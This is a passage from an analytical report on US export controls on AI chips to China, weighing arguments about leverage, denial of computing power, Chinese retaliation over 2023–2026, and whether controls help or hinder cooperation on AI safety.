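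If Chinese companies depended on Nvidia, Washington would have leverage if it could threaten to cut off supply. But each threat gives China another reason to prepare for a cutoff, and Washington has already cut off the H20 once. Beijing's limits on H200 purchases suggest that it sees the need to prepare. The argument for leverage is weaker because China's government was mostly unwilling in 2026 to let its companies depend on Nvidia.

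### Denying chips to keep a lead

Supporters of the 2026 bills think computing power is the one important input to AI that China cannot quickly replace. China has plenty of engineers and electricity, and can copy published methods, but its factories still make only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's suppliers, and they depend on foreign machines. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, calls the Match Act "critical to protecting U.S. and allied dominance in advanced chipmaking". Supporters blame the mixed results so far on late rules and weak enforcement, and say each delay allowed China to stockpile.

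Huawei's low output and the complaints of Chinese developers support the case for denial. The shrinking gap on cyber tests counts against it, since AISI measured that improvement after more than three years of controls. Supporters can attribute the improvement to diverted and rented chips, but if the controls are always too leaky to judge, no result could show that they had failed. The November 2026 rule offers a fairer test because it should reduce rented computing power fairly suddenly. If BIS enforces it and Chinese developers keep releasing comparable models on the same schedule through 2027, the case for denial will look much weaker.

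### Retaliation and co-operation

Others object that the controls provoke China and make it harder for the United States and China to manage the risks of AI together. Some of China's retaliation came very soon after American measures. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips. In December 2024 it opened a competition investigation into Nvidia, a week after new American chip controls and its own ban on mineral exports to the United States.

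The most serious clash came in autumn 2025. On 29 September BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Ten days later China announced that it would require licences for foreign-made goods containing even tiny amounts of its rare earths, a rule resembling America's foreign direct product rule. In November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met, both governments suspended their measures for a year. China had shown that it could make the United States suspend a control, which strengthens the argument that controls have limits. Export controls were not the only cause of the clash, because China also had other grievances, above all American tariffs.

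Beijing also objected to the three congressional bills, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). But the dispute has not stopped other business. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China ordered 200 Boeing aircraft, although its companies still could not buy Nvidia's best chips.

Whether controls block co-operation on AI safety is harder to judge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that they could help, because American companies can safely slow down only by as much as they are ahead. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead ever seems large enough, nobody will use the time gained from controls to slow down. To test Amodei's argument, a government could say in advance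 how many months it needed and what it would do once it had them.
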